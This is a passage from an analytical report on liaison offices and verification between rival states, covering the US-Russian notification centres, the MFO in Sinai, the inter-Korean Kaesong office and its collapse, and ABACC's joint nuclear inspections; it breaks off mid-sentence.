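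A dispute over taxes and liability blocked the joint centre, which was meant to prevent accidental war. The cost of converting one building was probably not the main issue. The American government was paying for other work in Russia and had reason to worry that accepting liability in one project would weaken its position in the rest. Neither side was under much pressure to compromise, because they had no fixed deadline like 31 December 1999 and the paired centres were already exchanging notices of missile launches. The negotiators could have avoided the problem by settling taxes and liability before they signed, as the START I negotiators had done with the taxes of resident monitors.

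The delay also held up a simpler measure. In December 2000 the two governments signed a second memorandum, agreeing to notify each other of planned missile and space launches. They tied the notification system to the Moscow centre, which was to store the notices, and gave themselves a year to implement the memorandum. They already had the line and duty officers needed to send notices, but the 2008 cable lists the system as blocked by the same dispute.

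### What survived after 2022

The paired centres avoided these problems because neither government had to build anything in the other's country or have foreign officers work beside its own. In Colorado, the Americans supplied the building, equipment and data, so the Russians only had to send people. The joint design failed in Moscow, where the plan put American equipment and contractors under Russian law.

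The messages continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That year the American centre sent 1,182 New START notifications and received 891, more in each direction than in 2021. Russia stopped sending them on 28 February 2023, after it suspended the treaty. The United States continued until 1 June, hoping that Russia would resume, and then withheld its own. The lost notifications included updates on the status and location of missiles and launchers, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ.

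The launch notices under the 1988 agreement continued, as did notices of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. The staff also kept testing the line several times a day. Which exchanges stopped and which continued probably depended on who benefited. Telling a rival where one's missiles are mainly helps the rival, while announcing a test launch protects the government conducting it by making the test less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

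That interest has outlasted New START. Space War reports that the Kremlin said it had notified the United States before testing its Sarmat intercontinental missile in May 2026, three months after the treaty expired.

Russia has also used the channel when it was not required to. In November 2024 it sent a notice 30 minutes before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reports that an American official confirmed the warning. According to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the Oreshnik's range was too short for the rules on intercontinental missiles to apply, but that Russia's centre had sent the notice automatically. The notice made American officers less likely to misread the launch, but it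 gave the staff in Washington no way to check what the missile was carrying.

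## The Egyptian-Israeli liaison system in Sinai

Egypt and Israel also keep paired liaison offices with a telephone line between them. Since April 1982 an outside body, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), has inspected both countries' forces near their border and given both governments the same findings, so the two armies' liaison officers do not have to rely on what the other side chooses to disclose. The officers then deal with whatever the MFO reports.

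### Four zones near the border

In the peace treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to leave the Sinai peninsula, which it had occupied since 1967, and Egypt agreed to limit the forces it sent back there. The treaty's security annex sets up three zones in Egypt and one in Israel (United Nations, *Egypt-Israel peace treaty*, 1979).

| Zone | Location | Permitted forces |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 480 armoured personnel vehicles |
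| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the borders with Israel and Gaza | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and the international force |
| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel and 180 armoured personnel vehicles, but no tanks or artillery |

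Egyptian tanks would have to cross two forbidden zones to reach Israel, which should give the Israeli army some warning. Combat aircraft and reconnaissance flights must stay over Zones A and D. Egypt's limits cover the whole of Sinai, while Israel's apply only to a strip along the border. Either government can ask to change the arrangements at any time, but both must agree to any change.

### What the liaison officers may decide

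A joint commission supervised the Israeli withdrawal, and the treaty replaced it with the liaison system once the withdrawal was complete. The Egyptian office is in El-Arish, in northern Sinai, and the Israeli office is in Beersheba. Each is run by an officer from its own country, with a small staff of other officers. A line connects the two offices, and each also has a direct line to the inspectors' command. Their job is to review how the annex is working, solve problems and keep errors or misreadings from causing a dangerous situation.

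Egypt and Israel had expected the United Nations to do the inspecting. In May 1981 the president of the Security Council announced that its members could not agree on this, and in August the two governments signed a protocol creating the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) instead. The protocol, available from the MFO, requires the liaison officers to meet at least once a month, alternating between the two cities. Either side or the MFO's commander can also call a special meeting within 24 hours. By comparison, the INF Treaty's commission met about twice a year on average.

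Egypt and Israel must agree on every decision. The MFO's commander attends when a meeting concerns the force or when either side asks, but he cannot make decisions for the two countries. The liaison officers refer problems they cannot solve to their military superiors, and they have no power to change the force limits.

The MFO has also become a go-between. The MFO's *Our mission* describes daily meetings between MFO staff officers and the two armies' liaison branches, and a yearly meeting of senior delegations in Rome. It does not record how often Egyptian and Israeli officers meet each other, so their attendance at the monthly meetings is unknown. Daily contact through the MFO could continue even if the direct meetings lapsed.

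### Inspections by a third party

The MFO runs checkpoints, patrols and observation posts in Zone C, and checks compliance in all four zones at least twice a month. It must also carry out an extra inspection within 48 hours if either government requests one. The commander sends the findings to both liaison offices simultaneously within 24 hours of an inspection. If the MFO confirms a violation, the country responsible has 48 hours to correct it and must tell the MFO when it has done so. The protocol sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

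A small civilian unit does the most detailed work. In 2006 it had 15 observers, all American, about half on loan from the U.S. Foreign Service and the rest former military personnel, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2006). Egyptian officers accompany the observers in Egypt, and Israeli officers in Israel. The observers sometimes travel in the MFO's eight Black Hawk helicopters, which the MFO also uses to support meetings between the two sides.

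Under this arrangement, neither army has to admit the other's soldiers to its bases. Inspectors from other countries are easier to accept, and fear of spying had helped to rule out mixed crews at the American and Soviet risk reduction centres. The disadvantage is that Egyptian and Israeli officers do not gain the first-hand knowledge of the other side's sites that the Americans acquired at Votkinsk.

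The force had about 2,000 troops from ten countries in 2005, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, but had shrunk to 1,164 by 2025, according to the MFO. The MFO's *USA* lists 465 Americans in 2026, the largest national contingent. The American officers and sergeants serve for one year.

Egypt, Israel and the United States split equally the part of the MFO's operating budget that donations from other countries do not cover. Crowe Bompani's *Independent auditor's report* shows that each paid $24 million in the year to September 2025, when the MFO spent $86 million. The United States gave another $10 million to protect the force from attack. Egypt and Israel together supplied about 55 per cent of the MFO's revenue that year, and the United States 39 per cent.

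### More Egyptian guards at Rafah

The two governments first changed the force limits in 2005, when Israel was about to withdraw from Gaza. The Egyptian side of the Gaza border was in Zone C, where Egypt could station only police. Israel asked for Egyptian border guards there, and the talks took 18 months, according to StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2005), a short item on a military news site.

Egypt sought a larger deployment than Israel wanted. Its negotiators presented the guards as the first step towards stationing several thousand troops along the whole border with Israel, the Washington Institute reports, and many Israelis feared that this would undo the demilitarisation of Sinai. The negotiators addressed these fears by making the agreement subject to the peace treaty, presenting it as a procedural matter between two armies, and listing the forces and equipment that Egypt could bring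 in.

Two generals signed the agreement on 1 September 2005 at a military base near Cairo. It provided for 750 lightly armed guards, whose main task was to stop weapons smuggling, according to Dawn's *Egypt, Israel sign Gaza border deal* (2005). The MFO began monitoring the guards the same day. Egypt cannot reduce or withdraw them without Israel's consent.

The governments amended these terms in 2007, 2018 and 2021. The 2021 amendment shows who has to approve an increase in forces. On 7 November, senior officers from both armies met as the Joint Military Committee at the MFO's South Camp in Sinai, where the MFO hosted them and gave technical support, according to MFO's *News & Media*. Major General Oded Basiuk, head of the Israeli army's Operations Directorate, led the Israeli delegation. The officers signed an amendment allowing more Egyptian forces around Rafah, on the Gaza border, and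 Israel's security cabinet approved it, according to an Israeli army statement quoted in Ynet's *Egypt to increase security forces at Gaza border*.

Egypt's armed forces announced the change the next day (El-Gundy 2021, *Egypt increases number of guards on borders with Israel*). The Egyptian spokesman said that it covered both the number of guards and "their capabilities" (Hendawi 2021, *Egypt to boost border guard patrol on Sinai frontier with Gaza*). It is unclear which government asked for the increase. The fact that only Egypt gained troops does not show that Egypt asked, because Israel had made the request in 2005.

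Middle East Eye reported that Egypt did not announce how many guards it would add. The MFO must know the number, because it checks the guards, their weapons and their buildings against the amended terms. Outsiders who compare Egypt's deployments with the 1979 limits may therefore mistake an agreed increase for a violation.

### Accusations since 2024

In May 2024, during its war with Hamas, Israel took control of the Philadelphi Corridor, the 14-kilometre strip of Gaza beside the Egyptian border. Egypt accused Israel of exceeding the limits on its forces there, and Israel accused Egypt of sending too many troops and heavy weapons into Sinai. Margolis, in the opinion article *Two Egyptian Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, puts the build-up at 40,000 troops. The treaty allows 26,000 Egyptian soldiers in Sinai, not counting the later border guards, so 40,000 would exceed the original limit by more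 than half. But the figure comes from a single critic of Egypt, and Israel had approved some of the extra forces.

In January 2025 Yehiel Leiter, the Israeli ambassador to the United States, said that Egypt had built bases in Sinai suitable only for offensive operations. Israel protested to Egypt soon afterwards, according to JNS's *Israel challenges Egypt on secret Sinai military buildup*. Egyptian officials proposed American mediation and faster talks between the two countries. They also said that people who wanted to damage relations were spreading edited and fabricated videos of the Egyptian army.

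Israelis disagreed about how serious the build-up was. In JNS's *Cairo ups Sinai military presence in violation of peace treaty*, Ruth Wasserman Lande, a former deputy ambassador to Cairo, said it went far beyond earlier violations. An unnamed source in the same article said that checks with Israeli military intelligence had confirmed violations but that the situation was better than in the past.

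Both JNS articles report that Egypt had been sending in troops first and requesting approval afterwards, and that Israel always gave it. Yagil Henkin, an Israeli military expert, called this "creeping annexation" and complained that the troops stayed after the need for them had passed. Egypt justified the deployments by citing its fight against the Islamic State group in Sinai. According to Lebanon24, the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* accepted that this fight had required more troops but asked why they were still there once the threat had receded.

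Approving troops after they arrive is very different from the procedure at Rafah, because Israel can then refuse only by demanding their withdrawal, which risks a crisis. Israel's approval makes the deployment legitimate, but the tanks are still closer to the border, and the original limits provide less warning. Israeli leaders may have thought this was worth accepting while Egypt was fighting a group that threatened both countries.

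Neither JNS account of the dispute mentions the liaison offices or whether Israel requested an extra MFO inspection. The articles describe messages between senior officials and approvals by the Israeli prime minister. Working contacts may well have continued out of public view. The MFO reports that both countries sent delegations to its annual meeting in Rome on 10 February 2025 and again in January 2026. At the second meeting, the MFO cited its "best efforts to facilitate dialogue" over the past year, which suggests that the two countries needed some help with that dialogue.

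The liaison officers could probably have done little about the main complaint. They can correct a mistake or explain why a unit is in the wrong place, but Egypt had deployed these forces deliberately, so only the two governments could decide whether the troops would stay.

Relations remained tense in 2026, although Egyptian troops had joined the international force in Gaza by June (Egypt Independent, *Photos*, 2026). In August the Lebanese newspaper Addiyar described a dispute over new Israeli installations near the Egyptian border. An Israeli website said they were defensive technology, not a military base. The treaty permits Israel to operate early warning systems in Zone D, so such installations could be legal, depending on what they contain.

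### Why the liaison system has lasted

Shared enemies explain the changes to the limits better than they explain the system's survival. Smuggling into Gaza led to the 2005 agreement, and the Islamic State group gave Israel a reason to tolerate more Egyptian troops. But the liaison system had lasted 23 years before the first of these changes, and it has continued since the Islamic State threat declined.

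American support is important to the MFO, but Egypt and Israel together pay more than half of its costs, which suggests that they want its services. American soldiers would be harder to replace than American money, since they make up about two-fifths of the force. The United States also gives both countries much larger sums in military aid. This aid gives them a good reason to keep the treaty, but it explains less well why their officers keep working with the inspectors every day.

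The Foreign Service Journal credits the observers' success to the trust they built with the officers who accompanied them. That trust probably helps with small problems, but it connects each army to the observers, not directly to the other army. The pandemic roughly tested how much senior meetings matter. The two delegations did not meet at the MFO's headquarters from the start of the pandemic until June 2021, according to the MFO, yet their generals signed the Rafah amendment less than five months later. The gap evidently did not prevent agreement, though other contacts may have made up for it.

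The inspectors are the most convincing explanation for why the liaison system, as distinct from the treaty, has lasted. Their reports give the liaison officers regular work, with a deadline whenever the MFO confirms a violation. Both sides also receive the same findings, so they can spend less time disputing the facts. They evidently value this, since in 2005 they gave the MFO the job of monitoring the border guards and kept it in that role through three amendments. But inspectors alone cannot sustain liaison. The Korean armistice also provided for neutral observers, and liaison there has lapsed repeatedly.

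The inspectors help because both governments still want the treaty, even when they quarrel about Sinai. WAFA's *Egypt rejects Israeli minister's remarks over Sinai* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 an Egyptian source dismissed remarks about the peninsula by Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, as empty threats made for electoral purposes. Less than two weeks later, the MFO announced that both governments had approved Brigadier General Grant Motley of New Zealand as its next commander.

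## The Korean liaison offices and their lapses in attendance

North and South Korea never signed a peace treaty. The armistice of July 1953 left them with a border called the Military Demarcation Line, a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide around it, and a commission of neutral officers to supervise both armies. The two governments later added telephone lines and, in 2018, a joint office in the North Korean border town of Kaesong. North Korea has stopped using each of them at some point.

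### Neutral officers without access

The armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their armies in Korea, though they could replace troops and weapons one for one. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had the job of checking this. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that ten teams, five in each Korea, watched the only places where troops and weapons could legally enter. Ten mobile teams could investigate elsewhere.

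The four delegations began with about 770 people, but their inspectors saw almost nothing in the North. They had to announce each check two hours ahead and could not see original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they inspected about four trains a week, and the results always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. At Sinuiju in November 1953, the head of the Swedish delegation and a party of about 30 found boxes of apples and some scrap. James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, wrote of strong evidence that weapons and aircraft were arriving through other places.

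The mobile teams should have caught that, but the commission often split two against two. In October 1953 the Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed a visit to Uiju airfield, where the North had allegedly brought in jet fighters hidden in crates. When the team went, it found no crates, the base commander refused to show his log, and the commission never issued a joint report. Inspectors in the South met similar restrictions from April 1954. The United Nations Command cancelled the supervision in 1956 and the ban on new weapons a year later.

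Jonsson finds that both Koreas wanted the commission to stay, and it survived as a regular meeting at Panmunjom, a village on the demarcation line. After the Cold War the North lost both its nominees. The Czechoslovak delegation left in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, though Polish officers still visit from the southern side. Stars and Stripes (2007) reported the commission's 3,000th meeting in January 2007, an average of slightly more than one a week since 1953.

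Rear Admiral Anders Grenstad, who led the Swedish delegation, says in *Korean War Relic Steadfastly Monitors 58-Year Truce* (Herman, 2011) that each week he and the Swiss general signed a summary of the results, opened the door on the northern side, waved the papers and put them in a mailbox that the North Koreans never emptied. According to the *2023 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States* (Government of Sweden, 2023), Sweden, Switzerland and Poland were still holding yearly consultations on the commission's work in June 2023. Their nearly perfect attendance has not persuaded North Korea that they are neutral.

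### The Panmunjom line and the offices promised in 1994

The two Koreas opened their first direct telephone line in 1971, through their Red Cross societies. More than 30 lines eventually ran through Panmunjom, where each side's liaison officers worked in their own building and made routine daily calls. These were paired offices, like the risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, but their attendance was much less reliable. North Korea cut the link in 2008, 2010 and 2013, and restored it within a year each time. It stopped answering again in February 2016, after the South shut down the joint industrial complex at Kaesong, and resumed contact in January 2018, a month before the Winter Olympics in South Korea.

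These gaps in telephone contact began during political quarrels and ended when the North wanted to talk. Expense and danger cannot explain them, because a telephone call costs almost nothing and puts nobody at risk.

North Korea and the United States also planned to exchange liaison offices. Under their Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, and each government agreed to open an office in the other's capital once experts had settled the consular and technical questions. The Americans arranged to use space in the German mission in Pyongyang and chose diplomats for the posting, and North Korean officials looked for premises in Washington.

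The usual explanation for the plan's failure is a dispute over the route to Pyongyang. The Americans wanted their diplomats and sealed bags to cross at Panmunjom, and the North refused. Relations had also suffered in December 1994, when North Korea shot down an American army helicopter that had strayed across the border. The North dropped the plan in late 1995 and, as with the joint warning centre in Moscow, neither office opened. The plutonium freeze nevertheless held until 2002. International inspectors lived near the reactor, and their presence was evidently more important to the agreement than having diplomats in the capitals.

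### The Kaesong office and the military agreement

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea and Kim Jong Un agreed at their April 2018 summit to set up a joint office, which opened on 14 September in a four-storey building in the closed industrial complex. The South's officials worked on the second floor and the North's on the fourth, with a meeting room between them. DW's *North Korea and South Korea open joint liaison office* gives about 20 officials on each side, while Kazinform's *Koreas open joint liaison office in Kaesong* gives 15 to 20 for the North. According to Park's *Inter-Korean liaison office opens today, allowing 24-hour contact between two Koreas*, officials worked from nine to five on weekdays, and some stayed on duty overnight and at weekends.

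The two heads were more senior. Chun Hae-sung, the South's vice unification minister, travelled from Seoul. Jon Jong-su was vice chairman of the North Korean committee that dealt with the South. They agreed to meet every week, usually on a Friday. Liaison officers could pass on messages every day, but decisions would depend on the weekly meeting.

The North had no matching office in the South, although Oh reported in *Two Koreas in 24-hour communication at joint liaison office* that a South Korean official hoped the two sides would eventually have resident missions in each other's capitals. The Kaesong office lacked the mutual protection that embassies have, because the North could close it without exposing any staff of its own in Seoul.

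Five days after the opening, the two defence ministers signed a military agreement in Pyongyang. It set up no-fly zones along the border, banned exercises near it, and provided for the removal of some guard posts, joint mine clearance and joint searches for the war dead. It also disarmed the guards at Panmunjom. Moon's national security adviser called it a "de facto non-aggression agreement". *An Unprecedented Year, but Will Progress Continue?* (Foster-Carter, 2019) more cautiously describes the measures as confidence-building and the loss of a few guard posts as largely symbolic, since the North's heavy artillery stayed where it was.

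The Kaesong office had no right to inspect any of this. The *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense records that the two sides checked each other's work at 11 guard-post locations on 12 December 2018. The agreement also provided for regular meetings of a joint military committee, which would have been the natural place to raise a suspected violation, but the two governments never formed the committee.

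### Who turned up at Kaesong

South Korea's unification ministry counted 285 meetings at the office in its first 100 days, according to NK News. Foster-Carter (2019), in *Grinding to a Halt–Then Kim Pulls the Plug*, lists 188 of these as the liaison officers' regular twice-daily contacts. Two a day for 100 days would make 200, so about 94 per cent of the scheduled contacts took place, or possibly more if the schedule left out some weekends.

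The total of 285 overstates how busy the office was. The ministry's table of formal talks between the Koreas, *Inter-Korean Dialgoue for Each Field*, lists only 19 political and four military meetings for 2018, and none in either field from 2019 to 2024.

The office heads stopped meeting long before the daily contacts lapsed. Viet Nam News' *Koreas will not have meeting of liaison office chiefs this week* reports that Chun and Jon skipped a week in October 2018 because, the ministry said, both had just attended high-level talks at Panmunjom. They met on 7 December (China Daily's *ROK, DPRK hold liaison office meeting in Kaesong* (2018)) and again on 28 December (China Daily's *ROK, DPRK hold meeting of liaison office chiefs in Kaesong* (2018)). Their last meeting was on 25 January 2019, and on 22 February the North sent a stand-in.

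Five days later, Kim and President Donald Trump began their summit in Hanoi, which collapsed over how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for how much disarmament. By mid-April the heads had not held their meeting for eight weeks, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *North Korea has skipped Kaesong liaison office meetings for eight weeks* (2019). Lee (2019), in *Inter-Korean liaison office generates 'half success'*, dates the start of Jon's absence to the Hanoi summit, but Foster-Carter's dates show he last appeared a month before it.

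On Friday 22 March the Northern staff walked out. They said they had instructions from a "superior authority" and would not mind if the South's staff remained, according to Euronews (2019). Seoul kept 25 people there over the weekend. On Monday some of the Northerners came back, saying they were there for their usual shift. Foster-Carter writes that most returned, but a South Korean official quoted in Kazinform's *N. Korean staff return to inter-Korean liaison office* put the number at half the normal level, which would be about eight to ten people.

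The South then had 72 people at the office, according to The Korea Post. Most were probably support staff, as in the following January, when only 17 of the 58 Southerners there were officials.

| Period | Daily contact between staff | Weekly meeting of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2018 to 25 January 2019 | Documented for the first 100 days, at about 94 per cent | Documented on several dates, total unknown |
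| 26 January to 21 March 2019 | Inferred to have continued | Documented once, on 22 February, with a Northern stand-in |
| 22 to 24 March 2019 | Documented absence of the Northern staff | None |
| 25 March 2019 to 30 January 2020 | Documented at first with fewer Northern staff, inferred afterwards | Documented as missing until September, inferred afterwards |
| 30 January to 8 June 2020 | Documented by telephone and fax only | None, as the Southern staff had left |
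| 9 to 16 June 2020 | Documented end of all contact | None |

There were 72 Fridays between the opening and the closure of January 2020. Even if Chun and Jon had met in each of the 20 weeks up to 25 January 2019, they would have held only 28 per cent of the planned meetings, and they skipped at least one of those weeks. This assumes that no later meeting went unreported, which is fairly safe because Seoul was eager to announce one. In June 2019 Seoul was considering proposing a meeting between Jon and a new Southern head, Suh Ho, according to CGTN's *ROK names new co-chief of inter-Korean liaison office*. That September the North did not reply to an invitation to mark the office's first anniversary together.

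On 30 January 2020 the two sides agreed to suspend the office until the danger from Covid-19 had passed, and all 58 South Korean personnel were due to leave that evening. Asia Economy's *All 58 South Korean personnel working in Kaesong* reports that the North had proposed the closure. The two sides moved the office's work to new telephone and fax lines between Seoul and Pyongyang.

The final quarrel was over propaganda leaflets that activists in the South, including defectors, had been sending across the border. On 4 June Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, attacked Seoul for tolerating them. A Northern spokesperson then promised to withdraw the "idling" office (China Daily, 2020). According to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification*, the North failed to answer a liaison call on the morning of 8 June, for the first time since 2018, but answered that afternoon. It then cut all the lines (Masterson,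 2020, *Tensions on Korean Peninsula Rise*), and at 2:50 p.m. on 16 June it blew up the building.

### What the office achieved while it was staffed

The office made ordinary business much quicker. Before it opened, the two governments had mostly exchanged messages by telephone and a fax-like system. In the first month their officials met up to seven times in one day, and the office prepared talks on forestry, medical care and sport. Some of this work had practical results, such as the 50 tons of pesticide that the South sent in November 2018 for the North's diseased pine trees. On 31 January 2019 officials met at Kaesong to exchange documents about their road networks. International sanctions, which the liaison officers had no power to change, blocked most of the larger projects.

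The resident staff remained useful even after the heads stopped meeting. In January 2020 the North asked the Southern staff to wear masks, and two days later the liaison officers arranged the closure and the replacement lines. That same night, the North used the new fax line to say it was postponing the demolition of South Korean buildings at the Mount Kumgang resort, according to Aju Daily. These were small matters on which both sides wanted an answer. Nothing suggests that the office ever settled a dispute about the military agreement.

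### Did absence cause the breakdown or only signal it?

Better attendance might have saved the relationship if the absences caused the loss of confidence, and there is some evidence that they did. Once Jon stopped coming, nobody at the office could make commitments for the North, and the Southern staff could not find out why their Northern colleagues had left in March. People in Seoul lost faith in an office they had expected to work almost like an embassy. When the leaflet dispute began, no Southern official had been in the building for four months.

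But most of the evidence suggests that North Korea's leaders had already made a decision, which the absences revealed. The staff said they were following orders. South Korean charities heard the same explanation when their Northern partners, who had nothing to do with the Kaesong office, stopped answering telephones and faxes after Hanoi. On 12 April 2019 Kim publicly mocked Seoul as a "meddlesome" mediator. *Paved with Good Intentions* (Sigal 2020) describes that speech as Kim's response to the failed summit, after which opponents of engagement in Pyongyang had begun pushing back against negotiations.

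Analysts quoted in The Korea Post saw the March walkout as pressure on Seoul to get Washington to lower its demands. In an ABC News report carried by Good Morning America, Kim Yong-hyun, a professor at Dongguk University, said he thought the staff came back because the North did not want to appear to be refusing dialogue. Foster-Carter suggests that Pyongyang may simply have recalled the staff for a weekend briefing. A short absence like this can be hard to interpret, but a whole year without a meeting between the heads was much less ambiguous.

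The military agreement also suggests that absence did not do the damage. In May 2019, more than three months after the office heads' last meeting, the no-fly zones and the new rules at Panmunjom were still in force. The North had stopped replying about joint mine clearance and the search for remains, but it could have answered through any channel, whether or not Jon was at Kaesong. The leaflet dispute escalated even after Seoul had got a message through. The unification ministry announced within hours of Kim Yo-jong's first statement that it was preparing a law against the leaflets.

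The absence of South Koreans from Kaesong after January 2020 probably made it easier for the North to demolish the liaison office. If the 58 who lived there had stayed, the North would have had to expel them first or risk killing them.

Seoul could have used attendance as an early warning. Jon's absence in February 2019 suggested that the North was losing interest before the Hanoi summit provided an obvious explanation. A government watching for such signs needs to track who attends as well as how many, because junior staff at Kaesong kept coming long after the person with authority had stopped.

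### The silent lines in 2026

North Korea restored the Panmunjom line in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later during American and South Korean exercises, and resumed in October. By March 2023 the liaison office's only remaining function was twice-daily calls, and Seoul decided to abolish its own organisation for the office, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification Undergoes Another Restructuring*. The North stopped answering the calls in April. That November Seoul suspended part of the military agreement after a North Korean satellite launch, and Pyongyang renounced all of it. On 19 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung confirmed that all official channels between the two governments, including the emergency hotlines, were no longer working, according to VietnamPlus' *Tổng thống Hàn Quốc xác nhận không còn kênh liên lạc* ("South Korean president confirms no communication channels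 remain").

Whatever its cause, the silence is now dangerous. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely* reports that many of the 1,292 markers along the demarcation line have disappeared and that the two armies disagree about where parts of it run. Since April 2024, Northern troops building fortifications have repeatedly crossed what the South regards as the line. Southern troops respond with broadcasts and warning shots because they cannot reach the North by telephone. A working telephone line would help if the crossings are mistakes, but not if the North is deliberately enforcing its own version of the border.

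On 21 September 2026 a mine explosion in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea and the United Nations Command concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted the mines south of the line, which it denied. Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then called on both sides to restore communication, including between their militaries.

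A month later, Kim Yo-jong threatened to restart propaganda broadcasts across the border, and the South's unification ministry asked for a communication system to manage the line peacefully, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026). On 23 October Seoul formally proposed military talks, which would be the first since October 2018, on the location of the line and on restoring the military telephones. The North had ignored a similar offer in November 2025, and observers expected it to reject this one too.

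## The joint nuclear inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil

ABACC, the joint nuclear agency of Argentina and Brazil, exists to carry out inspections, unlike the office at Kaesong. It has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and a small liaison office in Buenos Aires, and it has sent inspectors into nuclear plants in both countries since 1992.

### From plant visits to a treaty

Military governments ran Argentina and Brazil for much of the 1970s. Both countries refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they considered discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1975 Brazil signed a large deal with West Germany for reactors and fuel technology. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, told his National Security Council that the country did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should leave the option open. Both Argentina and Brazil learned to enrich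 uranium in plants outside international safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

The rivalry began to ease in 1980, when the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. According to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, exchanges of information under that agreement gave each country some knowledge of the other's programme. In 1985 two civilian presidents, José Sarney of Brazil and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina, met at Puerto Iguazú. Sarney then toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's plant at Aramar in 1988. These visits verified very little, since a president cannot take measurements on a tour. But each government had let its rival into a plant that had no international safeguards, which made regular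 inspections easier to propose.

On 18 July 1991 the two governments signed the agreement that created ABACC, and both congresses approved it in less than five months. That December they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. It took effect only in March 1994, so ABACC ran the new system without the IAEA for about two years. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, argues that the Quadripartite Agreement was easier to approve because it built on the system the two countries already shared. Marzo is one of ABACC's two top officials and a strong advocate of the agency. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

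### Inspectors on loan

A four-member Commission, with two members from each country, sets ABACC's policy. A Secretariat of six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, with 11 support staff, does the daily work, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). One country provides the Secretary and the other the Deputy Secretary, and the two officials swap posts every year. Tropepi and Danese (2025), the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, write in their joint letter *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* that an Argentine and a Brazilian jointly lead each of the four technical sections. A section head who wanted to conceal a result would therefore have to hide it from a co-head from the other country.

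Each government nominates inspectors from its own nuclear industry, the Commission appoints them, and the Secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Each inspector works at plants in the other country. During a mission an inspector answers only to the Secretary and may not accept instructions from any government, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2015* (2017).

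In 2024 the pool of inspectors had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and the Secretariat called up 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines. They made 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant design, which took 387 inspector-days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina. If nobody inspected at home, the Argentines called up spent an average of about 14 days each in Brazilian plants, and the Brazilians about six days each in Argentine ones. Part of the imbalance came from the Angra 2 power station in Brazil, where inspectors were present almost continuously from April to September while the plant moved used fuel into dry storage.

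Marzo says that three or four ABACC inspectors are on mission on an average day. The 543 inspector-days of 2024 average only 1.5 inspectors a day. The annual report also lists about 1,200 days of inspector "availability", or 3.3 a day, so Marzo's figure probably includes travel and preparation.

ABACC is small and fairly cheap to run. In 2015 it made 110 inspections on a budget of about $5 million. Borrowing inspectors probably keeps costs down, and it has given the agency people who know the equipment, since most had 20 to 30 years of experience. In 2025 the agency made 119 inspections with a pool of 98 inspectors. It trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026.

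ABACC has had excellent attendance, by its own account. It completed all the inspections it had planned for 2024, although the two countries' presidents were on openly bad terms that year. It also completed its plan in 2020, when Covid-19 emptied the Kaesong office. The Secretariat has a pool of about 100 people and needs only about half of them in a year, which helps because it can replace anyone who is unavailable.

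Inspectors now spend less time in the plants than they did in 2015, a change also seen at Novouralsk once the instruments were working. The 110 inspections of 2015 took 806 inspector-days, about 50 percent more than the 112 inspections of 2024. One likely reason is automatic monitoring. In 2015 inspectors had to be present throughout every transfer of used fuel to dry storage at Argentina's Embalse power station, and ABACC was planning to use an unattended system instead.

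### One inspection, from the books to the report

Before ABACC checks a year's work at a Brazilian fuel factory, Brazil sends it three kinds of report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The first, which may be monthly, lists each change in the factory's stock of nuclear material. The second lists all the nuclear material there on the day of the stocktaking, and the third gives the balance for the whole period. ABACC passes the accounting data to the IAEA electronically.

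The Argentine inspectors first go to ABACC, where they learn about the factory and collect detectors and metal seals. At the factory, they work alongside IAEA inspectors, and the operator's staff accompany them throughout. ABACC's inspectors coordinate these joint visits.

At the factory, the inspectors compare its records with what Brazil reported, using audit software that ABACC developed and the IAEA also uses. They check the containers against the list, measure some of them with portable detectors and take samples. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has opened a container in the months between visits. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment and took 49 samples of nuclear material in the two countries.

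The central calculation is simple:

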